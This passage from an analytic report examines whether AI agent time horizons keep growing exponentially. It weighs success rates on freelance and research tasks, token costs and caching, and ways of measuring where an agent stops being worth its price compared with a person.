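h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

The function b is the ability of the base model, and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is included only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ1 and γ2 set the sizes of the two curves. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

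In this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning became the main source of improvement just as gains from base models were slowing. Progress would level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it.

The preprint compares the curves by mean squared error. The last column below gives its square root, a rough measure of each curve's typical error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

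| Curve | What the fit was designed to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

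The single S-curve has the smallest error, but it is the only curve fitted to minimise this measure of error. The two-part exponential in the last row becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's if its reasoning term is set close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is eight times larger because it was fitted to optimise something else. The table is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

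They also proved a theorem about a simpler version, which multiplies together several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last one. The percentage growth rate can only fall in this version, so the theorem can't explain why METR's doubling times got shorter. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term is added to 1 and so barely affects the horizon while it is small.

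Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and said the data couldn't rule out continued exponential growth. They asked for both forecasts to be checked as new models appeared.

### How the forecast compares with later models

The single S-curve already looked doubtful when the preprint came out. METR had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

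Some of this increase came from METR's newer set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. Dividing the 12 hours by 1.55 to adjust for this still gives almost eight hours, well above the implied ceiling. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The two-part forecast hardly differed from METR's until July, so none of these models tests it, but those of autumn 2026 do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Cotra calculated that the growth rate of 2019 to 2025 would have brought the best horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If a work week is 40 hours, agents reached about twice that before the year ended, so the exponential that Ge and colleagues thought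 might be too optimistic was too low.

The preprint doesn't define a breakthrough in advance, and the two-part model doesn't predict when one will come. A defender of the model could therefore explain away almost any result by replying that another breakthrough had arrived. In this case, they could point to OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began to fall much faster in early 2026. Progress may well consist of overlapping S-curves, but nobody can use that idea to date a plateau without also forecasting the next technology.

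Forecasts of faster growth have also been less accurate than they might seem. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The best horizon in November was a work week, much closer to 40 hours than to the revised forecast, although December was still to come and measurements at this length are rough.

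### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended its tests to harder work related to AI research and development. The new tests include tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old set, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. According to Faisal, the exponential trend held, with the 3.6-month doubling time mentioned above.

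The human times behind these results are less reliable than before because most of those in the new set are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task would be very expensive, so longer tests tend to have weaker human baselines. If the estimates for the longest tasks are systematically too high, the newest models' measured horizons will be too long and the doubling time will look too short.

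Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

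METR called Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Scores on this task are therefore low but rising, which doesn't fit a plateau among the most capable models. Faisal notes that there are too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them.

Feedback is a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly tell whether a result was good. Tests can check code and a proof checker can check mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. Growth on METR's software tasks could therefore be faster than growth on most other work.

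Earlier comparisons across subjects give this concern some support. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all focused on programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, but there were too few early results to rule one out.

The level of ability also varies more across domains than its growth rate does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. On tasks that required using a computer visually, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. Progress wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any of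 the domains METR examined. However, the comparison dates from July 2025, and most of its tests had answers that were easy to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that the trend does not hold outside benchmarks. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart for models of the same general ability were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predicted.

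Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, and that conversion could account for part of the gap. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. But a gap of more than 30-fold is hard to explain by these effects alone, and it is a reason not to treat METR's trend as a forecast for ordinary jobs.

### What happens when a test runs out of hard tasks

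To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that an agent sometimes fails. The first version of its task set had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR raised this to 31 in January 2026, when it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the new set. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once.

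Because so few failures remain, the estimated horizon depends on a handful of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling time.

Uncertainty this large can hide a plateau or an early slowdown. Two models of equal ability might get horizons of eight and 25 hours because one happened to solve three more tasks, and the chart would show rapid growth.

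A test can also make progress appear to plateau. If three of 30 long tasks have faulty instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent will solve only 27. Several generations of models might then get nearly identical results while their abilities keep growing. Percentage scores can have the same effect even without faulty tasks, because they can't go above 100%. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 98%. The gains shrink from 40 points to eight, although each new model fails a fifth as often as the one before.

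Missing results can also be misleading. In August 2026, METR's page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR said it had limited capacity and might skip releases, so a gap in its chart doesn't mean that progress stopped.

Longer tasks only partly solve the problem, because the horizon may become less meaningful. Cotra points out that a month-long software project can usually be divided among several people, while debugging one failed test can't usefully be. Much of the work in long projects may therefore consist of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Their measured horizons would then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

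Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project into tasks clear enough for workers who don't know the whole project might take two months. A colleague at METR proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since that is closer to the part of the work that can't be divided.

### How reliable is the doubling time?

Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 suggest that individual horizons are less trustworthy than the trend. The first concerns the link between human time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's logistic curve with

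log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

where p is the probability of success and t is human task length. The number α is an AI model's ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line, so that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, and found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier.

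To check that the extra flexibility was justified, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Their best estimates beat the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Despite the flat stretch, the exponential trend still reflects a steady rise in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores α directly, the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's original estimates. Each score depends on a model's results across the whole set of tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. A tenfold increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. Their data end with Claude Mythos Preview, so they don't show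 whether growth continued through the autumn.

They also warn that f may be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than 30 hours. A steep stretch would make horizons grow more slowly even if ability kept rising at the same rate, which would look like a frontier plateau on METR's chart. A flat stretch would make horizons jump suddenly. Cotra's argument about divisible projects is a reason to expect a flat stretch, but there could be a steep one if the work requires keeping the whole project in mind.

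The other reanalysis examined errors in the human times. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and also accounted for failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

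The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that scales every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between any two of them. For example, if horizons of one and four hours are corrected to two and eight hours, they are still two doublings apart.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. The times on those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The growing share of estimated times could also bias the trend, in either direction.

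When METR published its result for Opus 4.6, some commentators noticed that the 80% horizon had risen much less than the 50% horizon, although the two had previously grown together. They suggested that growth in the 80% horizon might already be returning to its older, slower pace. Part of the gap may come from failures on very easy tasks, which can lengthen the fitted 50% horizon while shortening the 80% horizon.

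### The forecast of a return to slower growth

In early 2026, some forecasters expected growth in horizons to slow. They argued that horizons were growing about tenfold a year because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and that this scaling would have to slow once reinforcement learning took a large share of training compute. They expected doubling times to begin lengthening in 2026 and to return to seven months in 2027.

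Even in that forecast, the gain from the fast period would last. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years, it grows about 116-fold, compared with 11-fold if it doubles every seven months. Agents would then be about two years ahead of the old trend and would continue at the old pace.

By November 2026 the slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's time horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with the research, and it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

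Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. The estimate also covers only one company.

The forecasters may have been right about a slowdown in reinforcement learning but wrong about overall progress, because faster pretraining and AI-assisted research could have made up for it. They had named automated research as something that could speed up growth. Their forecast also runs through 2027, so the overall slowdown they predicted may still come.

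A return to seven-month doublings would be a large slowdown, but horizons would still grow exponentially. The best agents would go from 40 hours to about 130 in a year, compared with about 400 at the latest pace. Horizons would level off only if the other sources of progress slowed as well.

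## Agents at real work: success rates and bills

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score, so their fast growth doesn't show how much ordinary work agents can do or what that work costs. Evidence from freelance projects, company research and software teams is more direct but harder to interpret. People choose which tasks to give agents, much of the data comes from companies that sell agents, and there is rarely a control group doing similar work without them. Without one, researchers often have to rely on people's impressions, which can be wrong. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, cite a randomised trial in which experienced software maintainers worked more slowly with AI agents but believed they were faster.

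### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 12 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. They grade each project pass or fail, and the agent passes only if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

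In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. These results are strong evidence that the best agents haven't plateaued. Because people judge the work, the results also show that progress isn't limited to tasks with automatic scoring. The projects are better defined than many jobs, since each has a complete brief and no client who changes the instructions halfway through.

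The score doesn't include the agent's cost. Suppose a project would cost $200 from a freelancer and an agent succeeds 41.3% of the time. Each attempt can then cost up to $83 before the average cost per success exceeds the freelancer's price. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, the limit would have been $5. At Fable 5.2's prices, $83 buys about two million output tokens, with nothing left for input. Someone also has to check the work and reject the 59% of results that aren't good enough. If each check takes half an hour at $40 an hour, the limit falls to $63.

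The freelance projects paid about $22 an hour on average, so an agent has to be cheap to compete. The worked example of the half-life model used a wage of $120 an hour and gave an affordability ceiling of 49 hours. At $22 an hour, with everything else unchanged, the ceiling falls to 25 hours. The same agent can therefore be good value for an American software company and too expensive for a client who hires designers abroad.

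### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. It estimates how often the agents finished without a person stepping in, and groups the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Human task length | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
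|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate fell to 35% as tasks got longer, whereas the half-life model predicts a fall to 21% when task length doubles. If each attempt at a longer task costs twice as much, each success costs 2.6 times as much. The person's price doubles, so the agent's cost relative to a person rises by about 31%. The third step of the argument from cost therefore holds only weakly in these data.

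The kind of task affected success rates more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If retries were independent, a success would take an average of about 1.3 attempts for monitoring tasks and four for coding tasks. A single affordability ceiling for "AI research" would hide this difference between tasks.

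The rise since March depends on which tasks researchers delegated as well as on the agents' ability, and OpenAI cautions that the choice of tasks may have changed. If researchers had learned which tasks agents do well, success would have risen even without better models, while harder assignments would have lowered it. The figures also exclude the tasks researchers kept for themselves, so an agent given a random piece of OpenAI's research would probably do worse.

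A rough curve through the October figures puts the 50% horizon at about two hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. Differences in measurement could explain part of this gap. OpenAI doesn't count a task as a success if a person stepped in, even for one short correction, though a researcher may still save most of a day on such a task.

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. The 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 a day, more than double September's figure. OpenAI lists several possible causes for the increase, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the models and scaffolds behave. At $120 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 20 hours of human work. Success rates alone can't show whether the agents produce that much, because they don't measure how many tasks each researcher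 delegates.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an OpenAI survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten that used $24,000 of AI a day would therefore give up four people. At list price, that trade breaks even only if each person costs $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. Some researchers at leading AI companies may cost that much, but most engineers don't. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so the agents could be worth their cost even with lower salaries. However, the question was hypothetical, and the respondents weren't spending their own money.

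Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The Rundown AI notes that running time measures activity rather than the quality of the results. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

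Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Weighted by how long the tasks take people, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The method relies partly on ratings that Claude produced, and a supervised task doesn't have to succeed without help, so the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

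Customers are also asking agents to do longer work. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the share of Codex users who made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2% by May 2026. Requests that would take more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year, while the number of active users grew fivefold. If the tenfold figure counts all requests, the average user made about twice as many of them. The Next Web points out that all of the paper's numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Even if the numbers are exact, they don't measure how often users got what they asked for.

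### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell agents, graded models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and the graders held them to the standards they expect of human colleagues. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

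The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None of them met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An agent can average 82% and still complete no tasks, because a task usually has many requirements. If a task has ten, and an agent meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. Counting only finished work would therefore make the two models look almost equally useless, while their averages differ clearly. The value to an employer lies somewhere between these measures and depends on how quickly a person can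 fix what is missing.

The weaknesses were similar to those in METR's judgement tasks. On research work, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that can't tell its work is worse than a person's is a poor judge of when to stop or try again, so someone else has to check its work, which adds to the cost. Epoch is one small organisation that studies AI, and its tasks may suit agents better or worse than other office work.

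### Most of the bill is re-reading

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model answering a single programming question, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. The cost of re-reading the record of earlier rounds rose steadily, and the sudden jumps in individual rounds came from new material, such as a file the agent had just opened.

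*Harness or Model?* (2026) gives the exact shares for newer models on a private set of coding tasks. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's own scaffold, re-reading cached text made up 58% of the cost, storing new text in the cache 17% and output 25%. In a scaffold not designed for any one company's models, re-reading made up 65%. The second scaffold cost $164 more over the whole test, and $124 of the difference came from re-reading. With GPT-5.5, re-reading was about half the cost in both scaffolds.

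These figures are easy to get wrong. The study's first accounts counted some cached tokens twice and overstated the second scaffold's cost by a factor of 4.8 to 7.7. Errors this large could make an agent that costs less than a person seem to cost several times as much.

Everyday conversations show the same pattern. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, from the developers of the coding agent Shelley, plots the cost of 250 randomly chosen conversations and follows a single conversation in detail, which added a feature to a program for $12.93. In that conversation, cached re-reading was half the cost when the record reached 27,500 tokens and 87% at the end. These percentages are not averages across the 250 conversations.

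The conversations varied because the cost of rereading depends on the number of requests to the model as well as the length of the record. An agent that reaches 100,000 tokens by opening a few large files rereads much less than one that gets there in hundreds of small steps. The median request added about 285 tokens of input and 100 of output. In exe.dev's simulation, which used those numbers and the prices of Claude Opus 4.5, the cost of rereading overtakes all other costs at about 20,000 tokens.

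The point at which re-reading overtakes the other costs depends on the price of cached input, which was a tenth of the normal input price for Opus 4.5 and is a fortieth for Fable 5.2. If the other price ratios stay the same, that point is now about 80,000 tokens. Users can also lower the cost by starting a new conversation for each task, or by having a second agent search through files and return only the relevant parts. exe.dev expects a restart to be cheaper in most cases, even though the new agent has to read some material again.

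Developers may be able to lower the price of re-reading further. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson estimates that a 100-round session with Claude Opus 5 costs $16.31 in cached reading, or about 50 cents per gigabyte stored per hour. Renting ordinary memory costs less than one cent per gigabyte per hour. The comparison leaves out expensive networking, as Alderson acknowledges, and the extra computing that each new token needs when the record is long. Still, it suggests that part of the cost of long runs comes from how companies set prices, which they could lower without any technical advance.

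Peng and colleagues measured the effect of caching over 28 days in which a single developer used Claude Opus on a company's production software. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, and caching cut the bill by 88.6%, to 57 cents per million tokens. For the next 28 days, the developer used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own hardware. Repairs of earlier mistakes made up 74.9% of code changes in that period, up from 45.9% in the first.

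The total cost, including labour, was 40.1% lower with GLM if the company shared the hardware with other users, and 43.8% higher if it reserved the hardware for this work. A lower token bill can come with more repair work for people. The study can't show how much of the difference the model caused, because the scaffold changed at the same time and the project had progressed. It covered one developer and had no random assignment, so it is best read as a detailed example.

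### Expensive runs and unpredictable bills

The cost of having an agent do the same task varies from run to run. Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 bugs. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens.

Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Runs often get long because they are going badly, so this apparent single-model plateau doesn't show what would happen if a user deliberately raised the budget. AISI tested that and found it useful on several benchmarks.

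Failures also cost more than successes. All eight models solved 230 of the bugs and failed on 100 others. GPT-5 used fewer than 500,000 extra tokens on the bugs that no model solved, while Kimi K2 used about two million extra. Estimating the cost per success from successful runs alone therefore gives too low a figure. An agent that stopped early on tasks it couldn't solve would cost less to run, even if it solved no more tasks.

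Bai and colleagues also asked the agents to predict their own token use, letting them explore the software and run tests first. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. For GPT-5.2, making the prediction cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 it cost more than twice as much as the task.

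This makes it hard to sell finished work at a fixed price. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, calls the problem "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing" in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, an article from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Smith, 2026). A seller who charges per result has to cover failed runs and the occasional run that costs many times the average, while charging per token passes that risk to the customer.

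Better cost forecasts may come from sources other than the agent doing the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that a cheap test run can help predict the cost of a new coding task, and that describing the task more carefully can greatly reduce token use on some tasks. Some of the variation between bills therefore comes from how people write their requests.

### The move to usage-based billing

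Until 2026, many customers paid a fixed monthly price and didn't see what each task cost. In April, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and most of their competitors moved their main products to usage-based billing and sharply limited fixed-price plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*. Companies including Uber, Microsoft, Amazon and Walmart then cut their AI spending. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, links some of the worry about spending to agents that run in the cloud, where users can easily start many at once.

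Small tasks become expensive when they run often. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a business report that takes 280,000 tokens and costs $1. If it runs every 15 minutes, it costs $96 a day, or $2,880 a month. But the estimate depends on caching. At the 57 cents per million tokens that Peng and colleagues measured, the same report would cost 16 cents.

These cutbacks are weaker evidence of a cost limit than they might seem. When extra use is free, people run agents on tasks of little value, and they stop when each task has a price. A company may therefore cut its total spending but still use agents for work worth far more than the tokens. More direct evidence would be companies giving long, valuable projects back to people because agents had become too expensive, but none of these reports shows that happening.

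The alternative to an expensive model is sometimes a cheaper model rather than a person. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model is worth using on difficult, complex or long tasks but is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. If a cheaper model does a job equally well, using the best model wastes money, even if it costs a small fraction of a person's wage. Customers could then buy less of the newest models even as those models improve and agents as a whole do more work.

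### Two large software rewrites

Engineers have used agents on projects far longer than any of these tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes one. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig. Claude converted it to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is almost 49,000 lines a day. To review them all in eight hours a day, the engineer would have had to read about 6,000 lines an hour, so they can't have read all the code carefully.

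GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, as Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two.

For a rough comparison, suppose the team had five engineers, each working 2,000 hours a year at $120 an hour. Their work would cost $1.2 million for one year or $2.4 million for two, and the AI bill is 5% to 10% of that. Three and a half months of the lead engineer's time adds about $70,000, which raises the share to between 8% and 16%. The supporting team's time would raise it further, but that time would have to be several times the lead engineer's for the project to cost as much as the human alternative.

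These projects show that very long work doesn't always cost more with agents than with people, but not that an agent can do such work in a single attempt. A year's work for five people is 10,000 hours, or 250 times a horizon of 40 hours. With a constant failure rate, the chance of success in one attempt would be 1 in 2^250. Even the logistic curve, the most generous of the three in the earlier examples, gives a chance of less than 1%.

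The calculation changes if the project can be divided into pieces and someone can check each one. If the 10,000 hours consist of 250 pieces of 40 hours each, an agent with a 50% success rate needs about 500 attempts to finish the project. A budget of $120,000 allows $240 per attempt.

Rewrites suit this approach because, as in MirrorCode, the old program serves as a specification. Tests written for the old program can often check the new one, and Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many kinds of mistake before the code runs. But with a new product, people may not know whether an early decision was right until customers use it. The argument from cost is therefore more plausible for long projects that are hard to divide or check than for long projects in general.

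Published rewrites, like announced solutions to open mathematics problems, leave out failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from them. There is also no control group, because the year or two of team work is an estimate by people involved in the project.

The price of a human team may overstate the benefit as well. A company with working software may have good reasons to rewrite it for $200,000 but not for $2 million. If it would never have paid the higher price, the agents made a less valuable project worth doing rather than saving the company $1.8 million. Such projects increase the amount of work agents do without replacing human workers.

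## Ways to measure the ceiling

To test directly where an agent stops being worth its price, researchers could give agents and people the same task with a range of budgets and plot their scores against what they spent. Published successes can't show this point. METR's survey of ability metrics describes several ways to turn such curves into a single number. One of these measures can show a plateau where another shows progress.

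### Scores, budgets and human prices

Let s_A(x) be the agent's score after it has spent x dollars, and s_H(x) the score of a person with the same budget. The score can be the speed-up of a program, the share of tasks solved or the probability of solving one task. The inverse, s_A⁻¹(q), is the least an agent must spend to reach score q.

| Measure | Formula | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s_A(b) for a chosen budget b | The score is still rising at b |
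| Score at a practical plateau | s_A(x) where the slope falls below a chosen threshold | The curve never flattens |
| Spending at a fixed score | s_A⁻¹(q) | The agent can't reach q |
| Returns to spending | Points gained per tenfold rise in spending, or percentage gain in score per 1% more spending | No single rate fits the curve |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | The agent is ahead at every budget, or the curves are nearly parallel |
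| Cost saving | The largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | People can't reach the agent's score |

Most benchmarks report a score at fixed spending, which is enough if the curve of score against spending flattens early. Some evaluators keep the budget low so that the best models don't solve nearly every task and end up with indistinguishable scores. Identifying a practical plateau requires a rule for when a curve counts as flat, such as Ord's saturation point or the one-point growth test of McFadyen and colleagues. The spending needed to reach a fixed score shows how fast an ability gets cheaper, but it can't be compared across generations if the older models lacked the ability at any price.

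Only the last two measures in the table compare the agent with a person. For work with a graded result, the expenditure horizon is the closest equivalent of the affordability ceiling. It is the budget up to which the agent achieves at least as much as a person paid the same amount.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to make a program faster. A person gains 1% for every $2,500 of paid work, and an agent that spends x dollars gains

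s_A(x) = 2(1 − e^(−x/500)) percent

For $250 the agent gains 0.79%, while a person would gain 0.1%. The agent's gain plateaus at 2%, whatever the budget. The agent's cost relative to a person's depends heavily on the target. A 1% gain costs $347, or 14% of the person's price, while a 1.9% gain costs about $1,500, or 32% of the person's price.

The two curves meet at about $5,000, the expenditure horizon, where both the agent and the person have gained 2%. Spending that much on the agent would be wasteful, however, because nearly all of its gain comes from the first $1,500. The saving is the person's price for the agent's gain, minus what the agent cost:

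5,000(1 − e^(−x/500)) − x

The company saves the most if it runs the agent until another dollar would buy the same improvement from the agent as from a person. The agent starts out ten times as productive per dollar as the person, so this happens when e^(−x/500) has fallen to 1/10, at x = 500 × ln(10), or about $1,150. By then the agent has gained 1.8%, which a person would charge $4,500 to achieve, so the company saves about $3,350. It should then stop the agent and pay a person for any further improvement. If it spends $3,000 on the agent instead, the agent is still cheaper overall, but the last $1,850 buys an improvement that a person would have made for about $490.

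The table shows how the measures respond to three separate changes.

| Measure | Original case | Person twice as productive | New model with double the plateau | New model at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $250 | 0.79% | 0.79% | 1.57% | 1.26% |
| Plateau | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Spending for a 1% gain | $347 | $347 | $144 | $173 |
| Expenditure horizon | $5,000 | $2,480 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
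| Greatest saving | $3,350 | $1,200 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Spending at the greatest saving | $1,150 | $800 | $1,500 | $750 |

If the person becomes twice as productive, the horizon halves and the saving falls by almost two thirds, although the agent hasn't changed. A new model with double the plateau doubles the horizon and more than doubles the saving. Halving the agent's price halves the cost of a 1% gain but leaves the horizon where it was, because the agent's curve is already flat when it meets the person's. Someone who tracked only the horizon would miss that improvement.

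Returns to spending can also look steady if the test stops too early. Raising the agent's budget from $250 to $500 adds 0.48 points, and raising it from $500 to $1,000 adds 0.47. A test that ended there would show no sign of a plateau, but doubling the budget again to $2,000 adds only 0.23 points, and doubling it to $4,000 adds 0.04.

### Cost-of-pass and nines of reliability

On many tasks, an agent can only succeed or fail. For these, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost per success, or cost-of-pass, separately for each problem. This cost is infinite for a problem that the agent never solves.

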